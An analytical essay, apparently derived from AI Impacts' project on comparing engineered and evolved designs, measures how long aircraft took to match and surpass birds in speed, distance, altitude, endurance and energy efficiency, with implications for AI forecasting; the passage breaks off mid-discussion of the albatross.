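# How long engineers take to match and surpass evolution's best designs, and what the speed of crossing implies

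## Why forecasters compare engineers with evolution

Engineers and natural selection have solved many of the same practical problems. Birds and aircraft both fly, fish and submarines both travel through water, and eyes and cameras both detect light. Living things had these abilities long before people built anything comparable. Machines have since overtaken them on some measures and still trail on others. Each case has a record of when the first working machine appeared, when a machine first matched the best animal, how much energy that machine used, and how quickly later machines pulled ahead.

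People who forecast the progress of artificial intelligence (AI) can use that record because the human brain is an evolved solution to a problem that engineers are still working on. Nobody can yet measure how long it takes to get from half the brain's ability to twice its ability, or whether the first machine to equal a person in every ability needs a hundred times the energy, but forecasters can try to answer similar questions about flight.

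### The AI Impacts programme

AI Impacts, a research group that studies when and how advanced AI might arrive, drew up a plan for this in December 2019. *Comparison of naturally evolved and engineered solutions* proposed collecting problems that both engineers and evolution have worked on, finding the best solutions of each kind that were easy to find, and recording how well they perform. For engineered solutions, the plan was to record performance over time, to show the approach to the evolved level and what came after.

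The list of candidate problems has 32 entries. Many concern movement, such as flying, hovering, swimming, running and jumping. Others concern materials and force (tensile strength, elasticity, adhesiveness, piercing), organs (pumping blood, breathing), the senses (detecting light, sound or chemicals in the air) and energy (extracting it from sunlight, storing it). Some entries are less usable than others. "Flying" and "traveling quickly" overlap, and "liver function" covers everything the liver does, which has no obvious single measure.

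For each problem AI Impacts wanted answers to five questions:

1. How long do engineers take to reach half of evolution's best performance, to match it, to double it and to triple it?
2. What does the curve of engineered performance look like around the point where it first matches the evolved level?
3. How much performance do the first matching machines deliver per unit of energy or mass, compared with evolution's best?
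4. Once engineers have matched the performance, how long do they need to find a solution that is also more efficient?
5. How similar in design are the first equally good machines to evolution's best solutions?

Each answer would be useful to someone thinking about AI. If machines took years to go from half of human performance to double it, people would have time to see them catch up and move ahead, but a sudden jump would remove that warning. Efficiency affects cost, because the first machine to equal a person at some kind of work might use so much power that few could afford to run it, and that might stay true for two years or fifty. Whether engineers' designs resemble evolution's matters to anyone who expects progress in AI to depend on neuroscience.

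This comparison depends on the answers being similar across problems. The more alike they turned out to be, the more strongly AI Impacts expected AI to fit the pattern. If engineers took a few years to match evolution on one problem and several centuries on another, a forecaster would learn little beyond the width of the range. A list of completed cases also makes engineers look faster than they are, because it leaves out the problems on which they have not yet caught up.

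The project page still carries a notice that the work is in progress and has no results. The plan led to only one case study, AI Impacts (2020), written mainly by Ronny Fernandez, which covers only the energy efficiency of flight in two animals and ten machines. The machines lead on one measure only because the group added a solar-powered aircraft in October 2022, and a butterfly leads on the other. Strictly speaking, the study answers none of the five questions, because it compares the most efficient fliers the group could find and does not establish when engineers first matched any of evolution's designs.

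### Terms

A *design problem* is a task, such as flying far on little energy, where engineers seek improvements and evolution favors them.

A *metric* is the quantity used to compare solutions, and the choice of metric can decide which one wins. For flight, AI Impacts used both distance per unit of energy and distance times mass per unit of energy. A monarch butterfly is so light that it flies farther per joule than a wandering albatross, but the albatross wins on the second metric because it carries a far heavier body.

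*Best evolved performance* means the highest value of the metric that anyone has reliably measured in a living thing. Of the two animals in the sample, the albatross has the higher mass times distance per joule, but someone may later measure a bird that does better.

*Parity* is the moment when an engineered solution first equals the best evolved performance on a stated metric. Whether it has been reached can depend on the metric, as running shows. According to Live Science's *Humanoid robots have outpaced human runners in the half-marathon* (2026), an autonomous robot from the smartphone maker Honor finished a Beijing half-marathon in 50 minutes 26 seconds, against a human record of 57 minutes 20 seconds. The previous year's winning robot took 2 hours 40 minutes, so the winner's average speed rose from 36 to 114 per cent of the human record in a year. The race establishes parity with the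 best human over 21 kilometres of road, but it doesn't settle whether robots have matched the best animal. *Why animals can outrun robots* (Burden, Libby and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the measurements for legged robots and found that animals were still faster at every body size.

*Performance* is how well the task gets done, such as how fast or far something moves or how faint a light it detects. *Efficiency* is how much energy or mass the task takes. Burden and colleagues describe a walking robot named Ranger that beat humans on efficiency but not on performance. It covered 65 kilometres in 31 hours on a single battery charge, using half as much energy as a walking human to move each unit of weight over a given distance. A person can still walk further, because body fat holds about fifty times as much useful energy per kilogram as the robot's batteries did. Ranger could also have tripped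 on a small rock if it had left its smooth track.

An *order of magnitude* is a factor of ten, so three orders of magnitude are a factor of 1,000. Relative to its mass, a petrol tank takes in energy about one order of magnitude faster than an animal's gut.

### Why the best animal does not mark a physical limit

The best animal is usually a poor guide to what is possible. As Burden and colleagues point out, an animal has to grow from a single cell, repair its own body and carry the machinery to reproduce. It also has to find and digest its fuel. Factories, workshops and fuel trucks can do these jobs for a robot or an aircraft. AI Impacts gave a similar caveat about its flight figures, noting that the albatross's body has many functions besides flying far on little energy. The caveat applies to the machines too, since some of them had to lift a person. AI Impacts thought it plausible that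 either evolution or engineers could do far better on its metrics by optimizing for them directly.

Biologists have tried to measure how far short of the ideal some evolved designs fall. Walters, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical morphospace reveals mixed optimisation of the avian wing planform*, used the outlines of 1,139 bird wings to generate a grid of 506 possible wing shapes, extending 20 per cent beyond the range found in living birds. They discarded 75 shapes whose outlines crossed themselves, scored the rest on four measures of flight, and then placed the real birds on the grid. One measure was aspect ratio, the square of the wing's span divided by its area, which is high for long thin wings and is associated with long-distance flight that uses little energy. No living bird came near the highest aspect ratio on the grid. Albatrosses and other ocean soarers came closest, but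 their wings were on average only 65 per cent similar to the best shape.

One likely reason is that albatrosses must land to breed, and longer, thinner wings make landing and take-off harder without wind. Soaring over waves also requires constant turning, which places its own demands on the wing. Hummingbird wings do much better, lying very close to the optimum on the combination of measures that suits hovering. The gap between the best animal and the best possible design therefore varies with the design problem, so a single factor cannot correct for it.

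The 65 per cent figure needs some care because Walters and colleagues worked from flat outlines with body size taken out. Aspect ratio also keeps rising as a wing gets narrower, so the "best shape" sits near the edge of the shapes they tested and has little to do with a physical limit. The study is good evidence that the albatross's wing is a compromise, but weak evidence of how much performance is lost. Fadel, Milla Carmona and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in insects. In *Morphological constraints in hymenopteran forewings limit flight efficiency optimization*, they compared 298 forewings of wasps, bees, ants and sawflies with 494 theoretical ones and found the real wings bunched in a region of moderate performance. Benton Walters, who led the bird study, said in the University of Bristol's *Most birds have not evolved optimal wing-shapes for flight, study finds* that for many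 birds, "good enough is good enough when it comes to flight".

Whole animals are still hard to beat. Burden and colleagues split running into five subsystems (power, frame, actuation, sensing and control) and found that, with few exceptions, the engineered version equals or exceeds the biological one. Electric motors convert more than 90 per cent of their energy into motion, compared with about 30 per cent for muscle in most animals. Yet robots built from these parts had less range, agility and robustness than animals, which Burden and colleagues attribute to how well an animal's parts work together. Whether engineers have matched evolution at running therefore depends on how broadly the design problem is defined. They surpassed it in motor efficiency some time ago, but had not matched it in running over rubble by 2024. When machines will equal the brain likewise depends on whether the comparison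 covers one task or everything a person can do.

### How an engineer can beat an evolved design

*The Wisdom of Nature* (Bostrom and Sandberg, 2008) gives the most useful account of when to expect to improve on evolution, although it is about drugs and genetic changes for people rather than machines. Bostrom and Sandberg ask why, if a change to the human body would be an improvement, we have not already evolved that way. A proposal without a good answer probably has a hidden drawback. They describe three kinds of good answer, all of which also apply to engineering.

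One reason is that the trade-offs have changed. Natural selection adapted the human body to life as a hunter-gatherer, when food was often scarce. The brain is about 2 per cent of the body's mass but uses about 20 per cent of its energy (about 60 per cent in newborns), and the width of the birth canal limited the size of a baby's head. A brain that was bigger or used more energy may have been a net disadvantage under those conditions. Plentiful food and caesarean sections have eased these limits for people, and the limits never applied to machines.

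Another answer is that people want something other than what selection favours, which Bostrom and Sandberg call value discordance. They compare this to a mediocre technician who could never design a car but could turn a new BMW into a crude device for collecting rain. This answer always partly applies when engineers compete with evolution, because the engineers choose the metric. A machine may beat the albatross on distance per joule, for example, but selection never shaped the albatross for that alone.

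Neither answer implies that evolution is a poor designer, since a much worse engineer could still do better under new conditions or when pursuing a different goal. The remaining answer, evolutionary restrictions, covers what selection cannot build or has not had time to build. Cells make things out of proteins, in water, with weak chemical forces. Adding a pair of carbon atoms to a diamond surface takes about twenty times the energy released by the reaction that powers most enzymes, so no animal has diamond teeth. For similar reasons, evolution cannot produce titanium skeletons or silicon chips.

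Selection also works by small changes to what already exists, so it can get stuck where every small change makes things worse. The human appendix may be an example. Losing it would probably have helped our ancestors, but a smaller appendix becomes infected more easily, so losing it gradually would have meant worse health along the way. Selection is slow, too. Bostrom and Sandberg cite a calculation that a recessive mutation raising fitness by 0.1 per cent takes 9,200 generations, or 230,000 years for humans, to spread from one in ten thousand of the population to half of it. An aircraft maker can put a gain of that size into the next model. *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021), an updated version of the argument, stresses that an engineer can also plan, working backwards from the goal and making all the necessary changes at once.

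Bostrom and Sandberg warn against relying too readily on evolution's restrictions, because evolution has often done with primitive means what engineers cannot do with the best technology they have. They add that a restriction must apply to the result, not merely to one way of getting it. Evolution could not make silicon chips, for example, but it did make neurons, which also compute. Its inability to make chips is therefore not by itself a reason to expect a machine to out-think a brain. One would have to show that chips can do something neurons cannot, or do the same thing faster or with less energy.

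## How long flight took to pass birds, and how the lag is measured

Flight has better records than most of the problems on the AI Impacts list. The Fédération Aéronautique Internationale (FAI), which certifies aviation records, has recognised speed records since 1906, and aviators have competed over height, distance and endurance for about as long. Biologists can now track a migrating bird across an ocean with a five-gram satellite transmitter. Each lag given here is the difference between two dates in these records. The lags range from about seven years for level speed to more than 120 years for time aloft, where aeroplanes are still far behind birds.

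### Defining the lag

Let B be the best evolved performance on some metric, and let P(t) be the best performance that any machine has achieved by date t. For a multiple k, call t(k) the first date on which P(t) is at least k × B. Then

lag(k) = t(k) − t(0)

where t(0) stands for the date of a chosen starting event, such as the first powered flight. Parity is the case k = 1. The other useful values are 0.5, 2 and 10. Ten replaces the factor of three that AI Impacts proposed, because it is a better test of whether engineers kept going once they had won.

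P(t) never falls, because a record stands even after the machine that set it no longer flies. The time from one multiple to another, say from half to double, doesn't depend on the starting event, because t(0) cancels when one lag is subtracted from the other.

### Level speed, worked in full

The fastest well-documented level speed for a bird is about 112 km/h, which a common swift reached in flapping flight. Biologists who tracked Brazilian free-tailed bats from an aircraft recorded bursts of about 160 km/h, but these were ground speeds, and the researchers had to estimate the wind's contribution. Lists of the fastest birds often give about 170 km/h for the white-throated needletail, a large Asian swift, but there is no published account of how anyone measured it. The common swift is therefore the safer choice for B, and the bat serves as a check.

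The starting event here is the Wright brothers' first powered flight on 17 December 1903.

| Multiple of the swift's speed | Speed needed | First official record to reach it | Lag | Earlier unofficial flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 56 km/h | about 70 km/h, August 1909 | 5.7 years | 61 km/h, October 1905 (1.8 years) |
| 1 | 112 km/h | 120 km/h, May 1911 | 7.4 years | none known |
| 2 | 224 km/h | 275 km/h, February 1920 | 16.1 years | 262 km/h, August 1918 (14.6 years) |
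| 10 | 1,120 km/h | 1,124 km/h, November 1952 | 48.9 years | 1,434 km/h, November 1947 (43.9 years) |

The date when aircraft matched the swift is fairly secure. The French pilot Alfred Leblanc flew at 111.8 km/h in April 1911, which matches the swift's speed within the error of either measurement, and Édouard Nieuport was clearly faster a month later. The other dates are less certain. The Wrights' best speed of 1905 passed half the swift's speed almost four years before an official record did. Nobody set an official speed record between September 1913 and February 1920 because of the First World War, so the official date for double the swift's speed reflects when record-keeping resumed. The Bell X-1 rocket plane passed ten times the swift's speed in secret, after a bomber carried it up and dropped it. Official records therefore give the latest date at which engineers reached a given speed,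 and sometimes they had reached it years earlier.

Using the bat instead of the swift raises B by 43 per cent but delays parity by only nine months, to February 1912, when Jules Védrines flew at 161 km/h. Official records then reached double the bat's speed in September 1921 and ten times its speed in March 1956. Aeroplanes were getting faster so quickly that the dispute over the fastest animal hardly matters here.

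A diving peregrine falcon is not directly comparable to an aeroplane in level flight, because gravity provides most of the power in a dive. A trained falcon has reached about 390 km/h, a speed that no official level-flight record beat until November 1923. If any falling object counts, people could have beaten the falcon in December 1783 by dropping a cannonball from a hydrogen balloon, about 127 years before aeroplanes matched the swift.

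AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* covers the same official list up to 1976, taken from Wikipedia without checking. AI Impacts looked for discontinuities, meaning single advances worth many years of progress at the previous rate, and found one worth more than ten years. In March 1956 the British Fairey Delta 2 raised the record from 822 to 1,132 miles per hour, equal to 19 years of progress at the earlier average of 16 miles per hour a year. Records then rose by an average of 129 miles per hour a year until 1965. Before the 1956 jump, aeroplanes were already flying at more than ten times the swift's speed, so the jump played no part in overtaking birds.

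### Distance, altitude and time aloft

The other three metrics have very different dates. Numbers in brackets are lags in years, counted from December 1903 for aeroplanes. The altitude lag is counted from 1783, the year of the first crewed balloon, because that row includes every kind of human-made object.

| Metric | Best evolved performance | Half | Equal | Double | Tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
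| Level speed | common swift, 112 km/h | 1909 (6) | 1911 (7) | 1920 (16) | 1952 (49) |
| Non-stop distance without refuelling | bar-tailed godwit, 13,560 km | 1928 (25) | 1946 (43) | 1986 (83) | not reached |
| Altitude, any object | Rüppell's griffon vulture, about 11,300 m | 1803 (20) | by 1918 (at most 135) | by 1918 (at most 135) | 1944 (161) |
| Time aloft, aeroplanes | common swift, 314 days | not reached | not reached | not reached | not reached |

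A young bar-tailed godwit, a shorebird, holds the record for the longest non-stop migration by a bird. According to USGS's *Juvenile bar-tailed godwit "B6" Sets World Record*, scientists from the US Geological Survey and two partner organisations tagged it near Nome, Alaska, to learn how godwits find their way on a first migration. It left on 13 October 2022 and flew to Tasmania. Guinness World Records' *Longest non-stop migration by a bird* puts the flight at about 13,560 km in 11 days and one hour, without a stop for food or rest.

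Two Italians, Arturo Ferrarin and Carlo del Prete, flew more than half that distance in July 1928, from Italy to Brazil. A Japanese aircraft flew 16,435 km in July 1944, but around a closed circuit in wartime. In the autumn of 1946, a US Navy patrol aircraft made the first flight between two places that was longer than the godwit's, covering 18,084 km from Perth in Australia to Columbus, Ohio. Doubling the bird's distance took another 40 years, until the Rutan Voyager flew round the world in December 1986.

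That last gap has more to do with geography than with engineering. No two places on Earth are much more than 20,000 km apart by the shortest route, so a point-to-point flight of twice the godwit's distance must take a longer route, which hardly anyone has a reason to do. When Airbus and the airline Qantas tested a new ultra-long-range airliner in July 2026, it flew 23,075 km from Melbourne to Toulouse, only 1.7 times the godwit's distance. The longest aeroplane flight without refuelling, 41,467 km in 2006, covered about three times the godwit's distance. A tenfold lag on this metric would mainly reflect how much someone wanted to set the record.

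The animal evidence for altitude comes from a single accident in 1973, when an airliner over Ivory Coast struck a Rüppell's griffon vulture at about 11,300 metres. No one knows how often these vultures fly so high, or whether a storm had carried this one up. *Historic trends in altitude* (AI Impacts, 2020) covers anything people sent upwards, apart from oddities such as objects tied to birds. A hydrogen balloon reached 2,700 metres in December 1783, and other balloons reached 4,000 metres in 1784 and 7,280 metres in 1803. The 1803 flight was the first listed to pass half the vulture's height, but AI Impacts did not search thoroughly between 1784 and 1803 and may have missed an earlier one.

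The date of parity is less clear. Uncrewed weather balloons probably passed the vulture's maximum altitude in the 1890s, and in 1918 the Paris gun, a German long-range cannon, fired shells to 42,300 metres, nearly four times as high as the vulture. Aeroplanes passed the vulture in the late 1920s. Ten times the vulture's altitude is about 113 km, where the air is too thin to hold up a wing, so only a rocket could get there. A German V-2 reached that altitude in June 1944.

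Whether machines have matched birds can depend on which type of machine is counted. eNCA's *Swiss solar-powered plane altitude record confirmed* (2026) reports that the FAI had ratified a class record of 9,640 metres, which Raphael Domjan set in 2025 in a solar-powered electric aeroplane. That is 15 per cent below the vulture's altitude. Solar aircraft without a pilot go higher. Kardoudi (2026), in *Solar plane soars to 47,600 ft, on target to fly 100 hours*, describes one called ApusNeo that reached 14,500 metres over the Canary Islands.

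### Whether any aeroplane has matched the swift's time aloft

Common swifts feed in the air, and ornithologists had long suspected that they stay airborne the whole time between breeding seasons. Hedenström, Norevik and colleagues tested this in *Annual 10-Month Aerial Life Phase in the Common Swift Apus apus* (2016) by fitting adult swifts in southern Sweden with tiny loggers that recorded movement. They recaptured 11 birds in 2014 and eight in 2015, and all but two of the loggers contained data. The birds had spent more than 99 per cent of their ten months away from the nest in the air.

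One bird was away for 314 days and made one recorded stop of two hours, so strictly it made two flights. But three other birds had no rest of two hours or more between September and April, about 240 days, so the choice of bird makes little difference to the comparison with machines. The loggers detected flight only indirectly, from the bird's movements, and could have missed shorter landings, but the birds were still in the air for almost the entire winter.

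The aeroplane that has come closest to the swift's time aloft is Zephyr, an uncrewed solar aircraft that flies in the stratosphere and charges batteries by day to fly at night. AALTO, the Airbus subsidiary that builds it, says one flew for 67 days, 6 hours and 52 minutes, ending on 28 April 2025. That is 21 per cent of 314 days and 28 per cent of 240, so aeroplanes have not reached half the swift's time aloft.

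Nothing in 2026 has come close to Zephyr's time:

- Skydweller, a solar drone, stayed up for 192 hours and 14 minutes, or eight days, before it went down in the Gulf of Mexico after a storm, according to Werner (2026), in *Heroic Final Flight Of The Skydweller Drone Lasted Eight Days*.
- Sceye (2026), an American company, announced a flight of just over 12 days by its solar-powered airship, which went from New Mexico to the sea off Brazil.
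- ApusNeo had been up for 80 hours on 6 November and its makers were hoping for 100.

The Los Angeles Times' *Solar-powered drone stays aloft for two weeks, breaking endurance records* (2010) reported that the FAI had confirmed a 14-day Zephyr flight in July 2010, and AALTO's *SOLAR-POWERED FLIGHT AND PAYLOAD* lists 26 days in 2018. Another Zephyr flew for 64 days in 2022. The latest record, 67 days, is 4.8 times the 2010 figure and came just under 15 years later. At that average rate of growth, an aeroplane would match the swift's endurance around 2040, some 136 years after the Wrights. This date deserves little weight, because it rests on four flights of one family of aircraft, and the latest record added only three days to the one before.

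### Why one technology has such different lags

Airplanes passed one animal record in seven years and another in 43, but have not passed a third after more than 120. Much of the difference arose because the first airplane was closer to some of these records than to others.

The Wrights put the airspeed of their first flight at about 50 km/h, or 45 per cent of the swift's top speed, though a strong headwind held its speed over the ground to 11 km/h. An aeroplane heavy enough to carry a person has to move fast to stay up, so the first one to fly was bound to reach a sizeable fraction of the fastest birds' speed. Engineers then had to make aeroplanes only a little more than twice as fast to match the swift.

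The longest flight that day covered 260 metres and lasted 59 seconds. The godwit's flight covered about 52,000 times that distance, and the swift's lasted 460,000 times as long. Engineers multiplied flight distance by about 70,000 between 1903 and 1946, a far larger proportional gain than they made in speed, but they took almost six times as long to match birds in distance as in speed.

A lag alone is therefore a poor guide to how fast a field was moving, because it depends on both the rate of improvement and the size of the gap at the start. To apply the seven-year lag for speed to another technology, one would have to know how far the first working version fell short of the animal.

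The lag also depends on incentives. Militaries and racing clubs wanted faster aeroplanes from the beginning, while almost nobody has had a use for an aeroplane that stays up for ten months. The FAI has stopped recognising new duration records for crewed aeroplanes because of the danger. Companies now hope to sell telephone coverage from the stratosphere, which gives them the first commercial reason to match the swift's endurance.

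### The choice of starting event

The lags above mostly start in 1903, and other starting dates are defensible. People had tried to fly for centuries. AI Impacts mentions Hezârfen Ahmed Çelebi, who reportedly glided more than three kilometres from a tower in 1632, and there are stories of attempts from as early as the eleventh century. Crewed balloons appeared in 1783. The lag to parity changes a great deal with the choice:

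| Metric and date of parity | From the reported glide of 1632 | From the first crewed balloon, 1783 | From the first powered aeroplane, 1903 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level speed, 1911 | 279 years | 127 years | 7 years |
| Non-stop distance, 1946 | 314 years | 163 years | 43 years |
| Time aloft, not reached by November 2026 | over 390 years | about 243 years so far | nearly 123 years so far |

"First serious attempt" is the weakest of these starting events. It depends on whether a serious attempt means a monk with strapped-on wings or an engineer with a wind tunnel, and choosing a different pioneer could shift the date by several hundred years in either direction. The sources are also poor, and the 1632 glide may never have happened as described.

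The balloon has a firm date and showed that people could leave the ground. It is the right starting point for measuring the lag in altitude, since balloons went on to set altitude records. It makes less sense as a starting point for speed, because a free balloon drifts with the air and so has almost no airspeed, and the aeroplanes that passed the swift did not descend from balloons.

The first powered aeroplane is the best starting event for speed, distance and endurance, because it was the first machine of the kind that later competed with birds. However, one can identify it only in hindsight. A forecaster in 1850 could not have known which kind of machine would succeed, or that the first example was still half a century away. The seven-year lag also excludes the time before that first working machine.

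Choosing an early starting event also makes different lags look more alike, because it adds the same number of years to each. Counted from 1903, the lag for distance is almost six times the lag for speed. Counted from 1783, it is only 1.3 times as long, and from 1632, only 1.1 times. AI Impacts planned to rely on the pattern more heavily the more similar the answers were across problems. If every lag were counted from the first known attempt, the lags would look impressively regular, but most of that regularity would come from the choice of starting date. Intervals between multiples don't depend on the starting event, which is a good reason to give them more weight than the lags.

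### Balloons, refuelling and rockets

The definition also needs a rule about which machines count. Including balloons changes the result most for time aloft. An American research balloon launched in the 1960s drifted for about two years, more than twice as long as the swift's ten months. If drifting counts, engineers passed the swift long ago, and it should count for an engineer who only wants to keep an instrument high up. But the balloon floated without spending energy to stay up, while the swift had to support its own weight with its wings the whole time. Engineers have yet to match the swift at staying up on wings.

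The distance record for a simple gas balloon, set in 2015, is 10,711 km, or 79 per cent of the godwit's flight. A more elaborate balloon, the Breitling Orbiter, covered 40,814 km in 1999, but aeroplanes had already flown farther than the godwit by then.

The official distance records exclude refuelling in flight, so they suit a comparison with the godwit, which fattened up in Alaska and then flew on what it carried. The godwit holds the record among birds for distance on one load of fuel. The common swift catches insects as it flies, and very probably holds the record when feeding on the way is allowed. Even at an average of 20 km/h, its 314 days in the air would come to about 150,000 km, far more than the godwit flew. A machine that is allowed to pick up energy on the way should therefore have to compete with the swift.

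That makes the solar aeroplane the fairest comparison, because it also gathers its energy in the air, while a refuelled aeroplane depends on somebody else to bring the fuel. In the winter of 1958–59 two men kept a small Cessna flying over Nevada for nearly 65 days by hauling up petrol from a truck driving beneath them. Osborne, in *Zephyr Claims Flight Endurance Record After 67-Day Sortie*, notes that Zephyr's flight broke a record that had stood for 65 years. The Cessna reached only about a fifth of the swift's time, so the answer for parity is the same whether or not refuelling is allowed.

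Whether to count rockets and shells matters mainly for altitude. Excluding them doesn't change the date when machines matched birds, because balloons had probably done so first, but it removes the 1944 date for reaching ten times birds' altitude. Requiring a person on board moves that tenfold date to 1961, when Yuri Gagarin reached 327 km, according to AI Impacts. AI Impacts measured height above the launch site in its study of objects, but height above sea level in its study of people, which therefore includes mountaineers. A goose crossing the Himalayas would have a very different altitude under each measure.

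Without a rule for which objects count, even debris from an accident could qualify. The highest object before the balloons in the AI Impacts data was probably debris from a gunpowder store that blew up in 1280. AI Impacts estimates that it rose about 2.5 km, more than a fifth of the vulture's altitude. A workable rule is to apply the same conditions to the machine as to the animal, and to fix them before looking at the dates.

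### When biologists raise the animal record

The date of parity moves whenever someone measures a better-performing animal, and godwits show how quickly that can happen. A godwit known as E7 held the record for non-stop flight for years, but BirdLife Australia (2022) says that other tagged godwits have since broken it several times. One flew 12,200 km in 2020, and another, B6, flew 13,560 km in 2022. BirdLife Australia says the 2022 flight was around 2,000 km longer than E7's, which implies that E7 flew roughly 11,560 km.

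Each revision of the godwit's distance record changes the date when aircraft matched it. In November 1938 British bombers flew 11,526 km from Egypt to Australia, about as far as the godwit E7, whose distance is a rough figure. A B-29 beat the 2020 godwit in November 1945 by flying 12,740 km from Guam to Washington. The longer flight of another godwit, B6, moves the date to 1946. As the bird record has risen, the lag from 1903 has grown from about 35 years to 42 and then 43.

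A simple formula gives the size of the effect when machines improve at a steady proportional rate g per year:

delay ≈ ln(new B ÷ old B) ÷ g

The formula is accurate enough to distinguish a small correction from a large one. The distance record rose from 5,809 km, Charles Lindbergh's flight to Paris in May 1927, to 18,084 km in the autumn of 1946, or about 6 per cent a year. At that rate, the formula predicts that raising B from E7's distance to B6's, an increase of 17 per cent, delays parity by 2.7 years. The delay in the records is nearly eight years, because the Second World War left a long gap in the point-to-point records. The speed record was growing by roughly 26 per cent a year around 1911, so the formula predicts that replacing the swift with the bat delays parity by 1.4 years. The delay in the records is nine months.

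The endurance record for birds needed a large revision. In July 2010 the solar aircraft Zephyr stayed up for 14 days, three days longer than the godwit B6 would in 2022, so an engineer comparing solar aircraft with godwits could have announced parity. Then in 2013 researchers published evidence that alpine swifts stay up for about 200 days. In 2016 the common swift extended the record by about another 100 days, according to *Common swifts' airborne life* in The Christian Science Monitor. These findings raised B from days to months and moved parity from the recent past to some time in the future.

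The same could happen again, since biologists have tagged very few animals. Aviators try to set records and have officials witness them, but the best swift on file is only the best of the handful that Hedenström and colleagues caught twice. Some untagged bird has almost certainly done better. Measured values of B are therefore more likely to be too low than too high, which would make the calculated lags too short. Judging by the bat, the error for speed is probably months, but it could be decades for a metric on which machines improve slowly.

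## How efficient flying machines are beside flying animals

Records for speed and distance don't show how much energy the aircraft used. The flight study by AI Impacts (2020) covers only energy, and its current version concludes that engineers beat evolution by two orders of magnitude on one of its two metrics. That conclusion comes from a mistake about one solar aeroplane. With the mistake corrected, the best bird in the study beats the best machine by a small factor, and the wind accounts for the difference.

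### What AI Impacts compared

The study's first metric is mass times distance per unit of energy, measured in kilogram-metres per joule (kg·m/J). A score of 0.61 means one joule moves 610 grams one metre. The reciprocal of this score is the cost of transport. The second metric leaves out mass.

AI Impacts chose its entries informally. It began with the Boeing 747-400, the wandering albatross and the monarch butterfly, picking the two animals because they fly long distances with very different bodies. All three scored surprisingly alike on the first metric, so the group looked for machines built to save fuel. It found the paramotor (a paraglider with a motor and propeller on the pilot's back), the pedal-powered Gossamer Albatross, which crossed the English Channel, and the Spirit of Butts' Farm, a model aeroplane that crossed the Atlantic on a gallon of petrol. The study includes several other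 aeroplanes "for reasons that are now obscure". The group also wanted very small drones but found no data on them.

| Flier | Mass × distance per energy, kg·m/J (range) | Distance per energy, m/kJ |
|---|---|---|
| Monarch butterfly | 0.21 (0.065–0.36) | 350,000 |
| Wandering albatross | 2.2 (1.4–3.0) | 240 |
| Airbus Zephyr S (added in 2022) | 111.7 | 1,490 |
| Boeing 747-400 | 0.61 (0.39–0.83) | 0.0021 |
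| Airbus A320 | 0.47 (0.33–0.61) | 0.0078 |
| P-51 Mustang | 0.38 (0.25–0.50) | 0.083 |
| Gossamer Albatross | 0.32 (0.19–0.46) | 3.3 |
| Vickers Vimy | 0.17 (0.081–0.25) | 0.038 |
| Spirit of Butts' Farm | 0.12 (0.086–0.16) | 32 |
| Paramotor | 0.079 (0.058–0.10) | 0.36 |
| Wright Model B | 0.078 (0.036–0.12) | 0.16 |
| Wright Flyer | 0.042 (0.022–0.061) | 0.13 |

Some of the ranges mainly reflect missing information about weight. For the jumbo jet, *Energy efficiency of Boeing 747-400* (Fernandez, 2020) multiplies a fuel use of 10.77 kg per kilometre by 44 megajoules per kilogram. Fernandez did not know how much the aircraft weighed when it burned fuel at that rate, so he used the full range from its empty weight to its maximum take-off weight.

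### A check from the physics of level flight

The first metric has a physical meaning, so an impossible score is easy to spot. Suppose a flier of mass m covers a distance d at steady speed and height, using energy E.

1. Its lift L must equal its weight, so L = m × g, where g is 9.81 m/s².
2. Its drag D is therefore m × g ÷ (L/D), where L/D is the lift-to-drag ratio.
3. Pushing against that drag over the distance takes work equal to D × d.
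4. Only a share η of the energy in the fuel or food ends up as that work, so E = D × d ÷ η. This share is the propulsive efficiency.

Putting these together gives

m × d ÷ E = (L/D) × η ÷ g

Multiplying a flier's score by 9.81 therefore gives K, the product of its lift-to-drag ratio and its propulsive efficiency η. The lift-to-drag ratio is also the glide ratio, the number of metres an unpowered flier moves forward for each metre of height it loses. Since η cannot exceed 1, K cannot exceed the glide ratio.

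The 747-400 passes this test. Its score of 0.61 gives a K of about 6. *A Simple Approach to the Energy Cost of Flying*, a teaching page from the University of British Columbia (UBC), uses a glide ratio of 20 for an airliner, and UBC's *Air Transport* puts the share of fuel energy that becomes useful work at about a third, together giving a K of 6.7. The teaching page also lists the fuel capacity and range of the older 747-300, which work out at 0.52 kg·m/J, or a K of about 5. The three estimates agree to within about 30 per cent.

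### Why the butterfly goes furthest on a joule

The monarch flies so much farther per joule than a 747-400 because it is so much lighter. Distance per joule equals K ÷ (m × g), so with equal K a flier of half the weight goes twice as far. The jet weighs about 480 million times as much as the monarch, but the monarch goes only about 170 million times as far on a joule, because the jet uses about a third as much energy to move each kilogram a given distance. Distance per joule therefore ranks fliers almost entirely by weight, and it is only a meaningful comparison between fliers of similar size.

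Mass times distance per energy removes most of the effect of weight, but some effects of size and speed remain. Part of an aircraft's drag rises with the square of its speed, while the part that comes from producing lift falls with the square of its speed, as a worked example for a 747 on the website Life Itself explains. Each flier therefore has one speed at which it uses the least energy per metre. *Air Transport* gives the cost of transport at that speed as

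(2g ÷ η) × √(C ÷ πA)

where C is a drag coefficient that depends on shape and A is the effective aspect ratio of the wing. Neither weight nor speed appears in the formula. For a 747, with C at 0.0155 and A at 7.4, it gives a lift-to-drag ratio of 19.

In practice, small, slow fliers have worse coefficients, because air behaves as if it were stickier around a small wing. *The influence of flight style on the aerodynamic properties of avian wings* describes tests from 1981 on the fixed wings of eight bird species, from swifts to hawks. The bird wings produced less lift and more drag than man-made wings, probably partly because of their small size, slow speed, rough surfaces and flexibility. The metric also leaves out speed. A 747 cruises about 20 times as fast as an albatross, and an airline would not accept a slower aircraft just to improve this score.

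The monarch's figures are very uncertain. In AI Impacts' *Energy efficiency of monarch butterfly flight* (2020), Fernandez used the metabolic rate of a different butterfly and guessed how much of the time a monarch soars on rising air. That guess matters a great deal because flapping uses an estimated 24 to 31 times as much energy as gliding, according to University of Toronto Mississauga's *Tactics and Vectors 98/99*. The best score assumes that the butterfly soars for 85 per cent of the time, and the other 15 per cent still uses about four fifths of the energy. On the same inputs, a monarch that flapped the whole way would score only 0.06 to 0.09 kg·m/J, about the same as the Wright Model B.

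### What the wind does for the albatross

The albatross's score of 2.2 gives a K of about 22, which is too high for a bird flying on its own muscles. To reach it with muscles that are about 30 per cent efficient, the bird would need a glide ratio of about 72, equal to that of the best sailplanes ever built.

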